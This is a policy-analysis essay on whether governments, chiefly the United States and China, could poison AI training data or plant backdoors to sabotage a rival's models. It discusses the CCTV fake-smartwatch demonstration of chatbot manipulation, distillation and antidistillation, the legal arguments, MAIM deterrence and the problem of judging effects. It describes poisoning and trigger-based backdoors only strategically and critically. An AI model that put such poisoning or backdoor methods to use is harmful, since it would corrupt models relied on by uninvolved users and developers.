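Leading Chinese developers have said they use Common Crawl, the public web archive that developers elsewhere also use. In *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), DeepSeek describes removing duplicates across 91 releases of the archive, and in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), extracting 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from it. 01.AI reported starting from Common Crawl pages for its Yi models. These accounts are more than two years old. Later reports by Chinese developers often give a total token count without naming the collections, so the archive's current share of their training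 data is unknown.

Chinese developers would find foreign text hardest to give up in mathematics and programming, because much of the best public writing on both is in English. A developer who dropped it would weaken its own model, which would partly achieve the saboteur's aim. Adding Chinese pages while keeping the foreign ones would do little against a backdoor, because every poisoned document would remain in the training data.

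The state is trying to enlarge the domestic supply of training data. In December 2023 the Cyberspace Security Association of China, a body under the internet regulator, released a basic corpus of Chinese internet text with about 50 billion tokens, a third of one percent of the number DeepSeek used to train V3. The National Data Administration has since encouraged ministries, companies and local governments to build what it calls high-quality datasets. Liu counted more than 35,000 of them by June 2025, totaling over 400 petabytes.

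At four bytes per token, 14.8 trillion tokens take up about 59 terabytes, so 400 petabytes would be nearly 7,000 times as much. Most of the total must be images, video, sensor readings and other industrial records. These can help train robots or factory systems, but they can't replace the web pages that language models learn to write and reason from.

Staheli sees China's advantage mainly in this kind of data. When Chinese firms put AI into factories, warehouses and delivery networks, every success or failure can become a training example, and the state can press companies and research institutes to pool what they collect. To alter these records, a foreigner would need an insider or an intrusion, not just an edit to a web page. But pooling could give China the weakness that Staheli sees in America's shared web sources, since a single bad contribution to a national corpus could reach every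 laboratory that trains on it.

### A smartwatch that didn't exist

Chinese pages can be just as false as foreign ones. On 15 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV used its annual consumer-rights programme to show how easily marketers could deceive Chinese chatbots. At its request, someone from the trade invented a smartwatch called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and a battery like a black hole. According to China Media Project, he used software bought openly on a Chinese shopping site to generate a product description, reviews by imaginary customers and praise from imaginary experts, and to post them online. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several were.

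The trade calls this generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Suppliers try to place a client's product at the top of a chatbot's answers, much as search-engine optimisers do with search results. A three-month subscription costs 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (roughly $520 to $4,765). One supplier told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place among a chatbot's top three recommendations.

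Chinese media presented the demonstration as poisoning. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) calls it "data poisoning" in large models, and the ministry's April warning treats training data and material that models look up later as parts of one problem. But nobody can train and release a new model within an afternoon, so the demonstration must have worked by retrieval. *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, from the Chinese data-industry newsletter datayuan, also links the weakness to retrieval. It says that chatbots are easy to deceive when a user has turned on web search, and that they tend to trust a claim more the more often they find it.

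The same pages could reach a later training set, but they are unlikely to give a model a lasting false belief about the Apollo-9. Chinese state media reported the hoax widely, so training data from that spring would contain far more reports that the product was fake than reviews praising it. False claims about a less famous fake product would not be corrected this way, because there would be fewer such reports.

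The 21st Century Economic Herald, as quoted by China Media Project, found that the most vulnerable chatbots relied heavily on Chinese platforms where almost anyone can publish, such as Douyin, Bilibili and Baidu's Baijiahao. Baidu also makes AI models, and ByteDance, which owns Douyin, makes the Doubao chatbot. A company that owns both a platform and a model can block other companies' crawlers and see which accounts posted what, but users still write the posts.

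Chinese platforms require users to register under their real identities, which ought to make poisoning harder than on an open foreign site. But the GEO trade found ways around that. The ministry listed account registration among the trade's services, and datayuan describes teams that spread material through huge numbers of accounts. A foreign agency could hire the same suppliers through a shell company, and they would have little reason to ask who the client was. The agency would then have pages on Chinese platforms, written in fluent Chinese, that a rule about foreign sources wouldn't cover.

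Commercial spam on Chinese web pages can affect models even though it has no political purpose. OECD's *Chinese AI Language Models Polluted by Inappropriate Internet Content, Study Finds* (2025), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises research from Tsinghua University, Ant Group and Nanyang Technological University on pollution by pornography, gambling and spam from the Chinese internet. Although the headline refers to Chinese models, the model named in the entry is OpenAI's GPT-4o. The entry links the pollution to unreliable answers but gives no measurements showing a general loss of ability.

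### Answers from American models as a foreign source

Chinese developers also get text from American AI models, which rules about foreign websites would not necessarily cover. Staheli refers to growing evidence that some Chinese organisations have used large-scale distillation to copy the abilities of leading American models. She cites Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders cannot check its records, so these numbers have not been independently verified.

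If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion. That is about a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data, but it would be a very large post-training set, and each post-training example has more influence on the finished model's behavior than a pretraining example does. A poisoner who could alter those answers would not need to get text into a web crawl or past the filters, and the altered text would compete with much less other data.

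Chinese developers can train on American models' output without intending to. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek said that it had pretrained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added synthetic text. But it acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. People often paste chatbot answers into forums and articles, so a developer who wants to exclude American output has to find it among ordinary Chinese and English pages.

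Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially supports users in mainland China, so many Chinese developers use relay services, which pass questions to the American model and return its answers. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that the ministry warned in June 2026 about data leaks and unauthorised transfers abroad through these services. A relay's operator can also change an answer or secretly substitute a cheaper model. A developer who collects those answers as training data would then be training on data from an unknown source, with nobody at the American company involved.

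It is uncertain what a hostile supplier could pass on this way. Draganov and colleagues' method of planting hidden preferences depends on the share of poisoned examples, and a supplier who writes the entire fine-tuning set controls that share. But their experiments give no evidence that the method would damage a rival's technical work.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), by Savani, Trockman and colleagues, describes a way to make a model's answers less useful to anyone who copies them to train another model. It adjusts the probabilities from which the model picks its words, so that its written reasoning teaches the other model poorly while the original stays nearly as accurate. This is data poisoning by the supplier, and it would reach the copier directly, unlike a poisoned page on the open web.

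Evidence that companies have used such methods is thinner. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons, but withholding text is different from spoiling it. Anthropic came closer in its February 2026 accusation, which said it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful for unauthorised distillation without making the product worse for legitimate customers. That statement doesn't document a Chinese model that learned badly as a result.

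A company that did spoil its answers would have to decide which users would get the spoiled ones. Altering them for everyone would harm paying customers who use the reasoning, and might harm researchers and allied companies that train on it with permission. If the company altered them only for suspicious accounts, it would give bad answers to any real customer it flagged by mistake. Relay services make such mistakes harder to avoid because they mix copiers' traffic with that of people who just want help with their code. The copier could also detect a general loss of ability before starting the expensive training run by comparing small models trained on different suppliers' answers.

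## American proposals to poison a rival's data, and the objections

Some American lawyers and strategists have considered having their government corrupt the data that another country's AI projects train on, which is more aggressive than an American company spoiling its own answers to protect its product from copying. Two law professors have asked whether international law would allow it, an Army lawyer has argued for doing it in secret, and a widely debated plan for deterring an AI race lists it among possible attacks. None of these sources focuses on public web pages, so their arguments may not apply to poisoned data that anyone's crawler can collect.

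### What international law forbids

Gary Corn of American University and Eric Talbot Jensen of Brigham Young University see China's mass collection of data as an advantage in the AI race. They have examined whether the United States could lawfully offset it by corrupting or blocking the datasets China uses, though they say they are not advocating this. *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, summarises their chapter on this question, from a 2024 book.

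The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against each other without consent or Security Council authorisation, except in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Building AI is very unlikely to count as an armed attack, so the United States couldn't plead self-defence and would have to keep any sabotage below the level of force. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning would normally stay below that level. They note that many people regard Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, as a use of force, but that no state has formally made that claim. Governments are therefore unlikely to treat data poisoning as a use of force if it only lowers a language model's scores by a few points.

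A second rule forbids intervention in another state's affairs, even without force. The International Court of Justice has described two elements of a breach: the act must be coercive, and it must concern matters the target state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen argue that whether the data is public or private may affect the second element but has little to do with coercion, which depends on the outcome the saboteur intends. Corrupting data could be coercive if the United States did it to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected right. States have set few precedents, so lawyers would have to judge each operation separately.

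Under international law, a state may sometimes respond to a wrongful act with measures that would otherwise be unlawful. Corn and Jensen conclude that the United States mostly couldn't rely on this rule either, because China's AI research doesn't normally wrong it in the legal sense. Poisoning would therefore have to be lawful in its own right. They think it could be, because no rule prohibits cyber sabotage as such, just as none prohibits espionage. They add that some operations would still amount to unlawful coercion.

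Under this reasoning, whether poisoning breaks the rule depends on its purpose, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it as a deterrent. An agency that quietly makes a rival's model worse might stay within the rule, but using the same poison to make the rival stop its project comes much closer to coercion, because the agency is trying to dictate a decision.

The analysis also considers only one attacker and one target, but poisoned public data can reach companies in countries the United States has no dispute with. The rule on intervention might not cover the damage there, because the United States wouldn't be trying to coerce those countries. An ally would still object if its leading AI company had to retrain a model.

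### Covert action against military AI

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, advocates poisoning a rival's data. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), he proposes doing this as covert action under Title 50, the part of American federal law that covers war and national defence. Covert action means trying to influence conditions abroad without acknowledging the government's role. The president must approve it in a formal finding, and Congress must receive notice. Conti would have intelligence agencies lead the operations, with technical help from the military, and start them in peacetime so that the rival's systems are already unreliable if a war begins.

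Conti's targets are military systems for reconnaissance, targeting and command. A drone trained on falsely labelled data might fail to recognise an American vehicle. He expects China and Russia to defend themselves by securing their data suppliers, checking datasets and watching for odd behaviour in finished models. He concludes that sabotage by a willing AI engineer inside the rival's programme would be the most likely to succeed, but also the most difficult and risky. He also suggests placing agents in foreign laboratories, military contractors or the organisations that store training data.

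The most detailed American case for poisoning therefore relies mainly on insiders. Unlike someone who publishes poisoned web pages, an insider can choose the system, see which data it uses and perhaps find out whether the sabotage worked. But a government with an insider could also steal the model or its designs, and it would have to weigh the damage from poisoning against the loss of a valuable source if someone discovered the tampering.

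Conti would also apply the principles of the law of armed conflict to peacetime poisoning, as a matter of policy rather than legal duty. One principle, distinction, requires attackers to target military objectives and not civilians. His example is corrupting the data for a model that identifies military vehicles while leaving civilian systems alone. Poisoning the open web would be hard to justify by this standard, because an attacker can't choose which models train on a public web page, and general-purpose civilian models are the most likely to do so.

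He says that poisoning may make mistakes more likely, especially if the attacker also uses camouflage or decoys, but he rejects the claim that it would "ensure misidentification". Even a slightly higher error rate can be useful on a battlefield, but a laboratory racing to build a better model can find the errors in testing and keep working on them until they are gone.

### Poison as one rung of a ladder

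The best-known proposal for sabotaging AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It argues that if a rival tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, any major power would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

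Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious measures: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres, physical attacks on them, and wider hostilities. Covert sabotage includes secretly degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. They mention data poisoning only briefly, in a list with corrupting a model's parameters and interfering with cooling or power. They see the unpredictability of training as an advantage, because even an undisturbed run can turn out badly and the victim may not suspect an attack. They therefore expect the diplomatic consequences to be small.

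MAIM would expose American projects to sabotage as well as Chinese ones. In Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the United States is ahead and China threatens sabotage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces the argument to three claims: China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence, China will therefore sabotage the American project, and America will back down to avoid a world war. Poisoned training data doesn't by itself create the fear of war that makes America back down in that account.

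A simple calculation shows how demanding deterrence is. Suppose a government expects a benefit V from finishing its project. Sabotage succeeds with probability q, and a successful attack wipes out the benefit and imposes a further loss C. If stopping voluntarily is worth nothing, the government will stop only when

q × C > (1 − q) × V

With a 10% chance of success, C would have to be more than nine times V. If success would bring lasting dominance over every rival, poison that wastes a few months of computing causes a loss far below that threshold. The poison may not even eliminate the benefit, since the developer can repair the model and continue.

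Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, make a related objection, quoted in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They argue that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. In the formula, C is then close to zero, and the threat deters only if sabotage is certain to succeed.

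Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival keeps going. Early attacks would show that worse ones might follow, and the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. They also expect the pressure to push both sides towards inspections and agreements, which would give them a reason to stop. This is a reasonable defence of the whole escalation ladder, but it relies on cyberattacks and missiles for deterrence. Poisoned data adds to deterrence only if the rival recognises it as a warning, which conflicts with its main attraction, that the rival wouldn't notice it.

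### Making the threat believable

Deterrence requires the target to know about the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to be common knowledge that each side is ready to sabotage, so that neither misjudges the other. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay that presents the same idea to a wider audience, also says the United States "must make clear" its position on destabilising projects abroad.

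A government can show off a missile without making it less dangerous, but proving that it has poisoned a rival's data helps the rival undo the damage. Suppose an American official privately tells a Chinese counterpart that several thousand false pages are already in the collections that Chinese laboratories use, and the counterpart asks for proof. If the official names the pages, the laboratories can delete them and go back to a copy of the model from before they were added. If the official doesn't name them, the counterpart can't tell whether the claim is a bluff.

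A government could reveal one planted fault to make its claims about others believable. This would prove that it had succeeded once, but it would also give the rival an example to study and a reason to examine its source. The rival still wouldn't know whether other faults remained, and the government might not know either, because filtering or later training could have removed them.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that ambiguity can strengthen a threat. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. In that example, though, everyone knows that the weapons exist and work, and the only uncertainty is when the United States would use them. A rival threatened with poisoned data can also doubt that the poison exists. Wildeford and Delaney argue more broadly that a state can't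 threaten sabotage convincingly if it isn't confident the sabotage will succeed.

Wildeford and Delaney also criticize MAIM because the victim may be unable to tell who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project whoever the saboteur is. That is plausible when the sabotage is obvious, such as an explosion at a power station the week before a training run. It is less plausible when poisoned data leaves a model slightly worse than its designers hoped. If they think the cause is a software bug, they will fix what they can and try again, without learning that another government objects to the project.

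MAIM also relies on both sides staying vulnerable. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, warns against burying data centres deep underground because a rival could see this as preparation for a bid for dominance. Cleaning data doesn't send that signal. Developers already remove bad pages because this usually improves their models, and no rival could reasonably demand that they stop. Vulnerability to poisoned data may therefore shrink even if both governments accept the logic of MAIM.

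In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose to deter conflict over AI by making the industry more resilient, so that an attack would not disrupt American progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. For training data, resilience could mean keeping clean copies and good records of sources. These measures would help against both foreign sabotage and ordinary mistakes, whether or not anyone has made a threat.

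### Months of delay and no clear result

MAIM is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have this process taking months to years to reach superintelligence. David Abecassis, a critic they cite, thinks it might take only days or weeks.

Poisoned web pages would take effect slowly on either estimate. Suppose American intelligence learns in January that a Chinese laboratory has started a recursion, and an agency publishes false pages the same month. A crawl might collect them in February, and the laboratory might build a new training set in April. If pretraining takes 90 days, no finished model contains the poison before July. The AI systems doing the research in the meantime were trained on older data, so the pages don't affect them. Those systems might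 design a successor that relies mostly on data they generate themselves.

The saboteur could plant the poison years in advance instead. But a deterrent threat has to harm the rival only if it crosses the line, and poison that makes a model generally worse would also harm a rival that had respected every limit. Nor could the saboteur reward good behaviour by withdrawing the poisoned pages, because other people would have archived copies.

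A backdoor solves part of this problem, because the sponsor could plant it early and use the trigger only if the rival crossed the line. The backdoor would have to be present in whatever model the rival was using at the time, and the sponsor would need a way to get the trigger to that model. This is hardest for the secret projects that would worry other governments most.

Even a successful attack might not delay the rival long enough to matter. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worries about uncontrolled superintelligence, compares MAIM with an earlier call for governments to enforce a halt to AI development, if necessary by bombing data centres. That plan assumed that outsiders could detect dangerous progress and that stopping it would prevent anyone from developing smarter-than-human AI, which a delay of a few months would not do.

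A state that poisons a rival's data also has to find out what effect it had. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments can't reliably observe a rival's AI progress. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but a better algorithm can advance a project with few visible signs. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A rival might also spread false information to seem further behind than it is.

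Arnold is writing about when to attack, but the same difficulty applies to judging an attack afterwards. If a Chinese model turns out worse than expected, the poison may have worked, but so may any number of ordinary problems. Let w be the chance that the poison spoils a model, and d the chance that the model would disappoint for some other reason. If the two are independent, then after a disappointing result the chance that the poison worked is

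w / (1 − (1 − w)(1 − d))

With w at 10% and d at 30%, the probability that the poison worked is 0.1/0.37, or about 27%. Even if the sponsor saw the result it had hoped for, it would have to conclude that the poison had probably failed. The unpredictability of the outcome makes it hard for the victim to detect the attack and for the sponsor to tell whether it worked.

This uncertainty can be dangerous. A sponsor that wrongly believes it has delayed its rival by a year may relax its own efforts or put off negotiations. It may also move on to a more serious attack if it wrongly believes the poison failed. Arnold warns that poor observation can lead governments both to attack needlessly and to miss a real danger. Poison with invisible effects adds to that problem.

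### Whose models would be hit

Staheli sees a "data monoculture" among American developers and says leading Chinese laboratories control more of their own data, which makes containment particularly difficult for the United States. If she is right, poison on the open web would probably reach a larger share of American developers than of Chinese ones, and the tool that American authors discuss using against China would suit China better. The size of the difference is uncertain, because Staheli gives no figures and Chinese developers have also reported using Common Crawl. But before approving such an operation, an American official would need good evidence that the poison would reach a larger share of Chinese developers, and commercial secrecy makes that evidence hard to get.

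A saboteur who wrote only in Chinese to limit the damage could still harm American models, because American developers collect Chinese text too, as the state-media study suggested. Companies in Taiwan and Singapore also collect it. The poison might also miss mathematics and programming, where Chinese developers depend heavily on English text.

Choosing a trigger that only the rival is likely to encounter limits who sees the planted behaviour, but not which models learn it. American models trained on the same pages could carry the same backdoor, and anyone who discovered the trigger could use it against them. If an agency planted a backdoor for use in a crisis, the rival might therefore use it against American models in the same crisis.

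The American government could secretly warn its own companies which pages to leave out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, and each one would need the list. If each had a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The real risk could be higher, because several employees at each company would have to handle the list. The warning would also not protect the universities, small firms and hospitals that train their own models or adapt existing ones. The government could extend it to them and to European developers such as Mistral, but then so many people would have the list that China would almost certainly obtain it.

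A saboteur can confine poison much better by putting it in a collection that only the rival uses. But such a collection is usually private, so the saboteur needs a break-in, a bribed employee or a compromised supplier. Narrower targeting therefore usually requires the kind of access Conti's insider has, and it gives up the main advantage of public data, which is that nobody has to break in.

### Retaliation, blame and people outside the contest

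Conti expects other countries to use poisoning against the United States and considers the country especially exposed, because its military and defence contractors use open, commercial and foreign data. The possible targets he lists include systems that identify friendly forces, interpret terrain and distribute supplies. He concludes that the United States should develop both defences and offensive methods. But the offensive methods would protect American data only if they deterred attacks, and that would involve all the difficulties of making a threat believable.

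The legal argument offers little protection, because if American lawyers conclude that poisoning a rival's data is lawful when it stays below the level of force, Chinese lawyers can conclude the same. If an American operation became public, Washington would find it harder to condemn the next Chinese one or to persuade other governments not to tamper with public data.

Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Poisoned web pages are very unlikely to do that much damage, which is one of their advantages over attacks on power stations. The danger is greater if the poison affects a weapon or a warning system. The victim might then have to decide within minutes whether a strange output was a fault, a deception or the first sign of a larger attack.

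Poisoned data could harm people outside the rivalry first. General-purpose models answer medical questions and help run businesses, and companies in many countries build on the same few models. Staheli points out that Chinese companies put AI models into exported products and infrastructure. A fault planted to slow a Chinese laboratory could therefore affect a warehouse or a transport network in a third country, where the people affected would have trouble tracing it.

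Poisoned military systems can also kill civilians. Conti acknowledges that a rival may keep using a weapon it knows is unreliable. A targeting system that has learned to confuse military vehicles with other vehicles may sometimes attack civilian traffic. Conti proposes triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, and he wants the United States to prepare for a dispute about who was to blame. A narrow trigger would reduce the risk, but the saboteur couldn't test it properly on the rival's real weapons.

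Poisoning public data offers some deniability. A false web page might come from a prankster, a marketer or a foreign agency. Staheli adds that backdoors can arise without any attack, from wrongly labelled or poor-quality data. A victim who found a backdoor might therefore have no convincing case against anyone.

The same uncertainty could lead a rival to blame a government for a failure it did not cause. If Washington openly adopted poisoning as a policy and a Chinese hospital system then failed because of a careless labelling error, Beijing could blame the United States, sincerely or not. Washington would find it almost impossible to prove its innocence. The policy can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but that knowledge makes American denials less believable.

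### The value of low cost and suspicion

Despite these objections, an intelligence agency could have sensible reasons to try poisoning. Writing the text costs very little. Nobody has to enter a foreign network, so there is no stolen password to trace and no agent to arrest. If the attempt fails, the agency may have wasted only some pages of text. It might therefore accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, though it would need far better odds before sending an agent into a laboratory.

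A dormant backdoor also gives its sponsor an option for later. It may never be useful, but a government that waits until a crisis to start planting one will be too late. An agency could accept that most attempts would fail and hope that one backdoor was in place when needed. This reasoning applies more to secret preparation for war than to deterrence, because it doesn't depend on what the rival believes.

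Poisoning could have an effect even if it never changed a model's behaviour. According to Hershkovitz, suspicion alone can lead officials to slow their decisions, overrule automated systems or stop using AI tools. Conti expects commanders who distrust a targeting algorithm to go back to slower human judgement. Checking can also cost much more than poisoning, since the defender has to search an entire collection for something that may not be there. A laboratory that added 2% to a $500 million training run for extra inspections would spend another $10 million, enough to pay for a great many false articles.

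This is the strongest practical argument for poisoning, because it avoids most of the doubts about whether the poison would survive and have an effect. It is uncertain how strongly a rival would react. Conti gives no example of an armed force that gave up an AI system because it suspected poison, and the reaction probably depends on the system. A commander can't easily test whether a targeting model will work in the next war, so doubt may last. Engineers who use a coding model every day have plenty of evidence about its quality, so a rumour is less likely to deter them.

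Published experiments have already given every developer a reason to suspect poisoning, even without an actual operation, and China's security ministry has told Chinese developers to clean their data regularly. A secret American campaign would add to the suspicion only if Chinese developers found some of the poisoned data. They could then study what they found, and the extra inspections might leave them with cleaner data and better models.

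The doubt would also spread to American data and models. If reporters revealed that an American agency had poisoned part of the public web, American companies would have to check their own data and perhaps their finished models. They would bear the same kind of costs the agency had hoped to impose on China, and more American companies would bear them if Staheli is right about their shared sources. Foreign customers might also wonder whether the agency had deliberately put anything into American models.

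There is no publicly documented case of a government poisoning public data to sabotage a rival's AI project. Hershkovitz's April 2026 survey describes four prominent cases of data poisoning. In one, internet users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages in 2016. Two were research demonstrations: the expired-domain and Wikipedia study, and a 2018 experiment on models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The fourth is the Pravda network, which spreads propaganda and has no known aim of making anyone's models less capable.

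Hershkovitz also writes that investigators have traced several recent attacks on public model collections and related services to contractors and other groups working in a grey area between business and the state. He names none of these incidents in that passage, so readers can't tell whether a government ordered any of them or whether the target was a rival's AI project. A successful operation might never become public, and neither might one that failed because the developer's filters discarded the poisoned pages.
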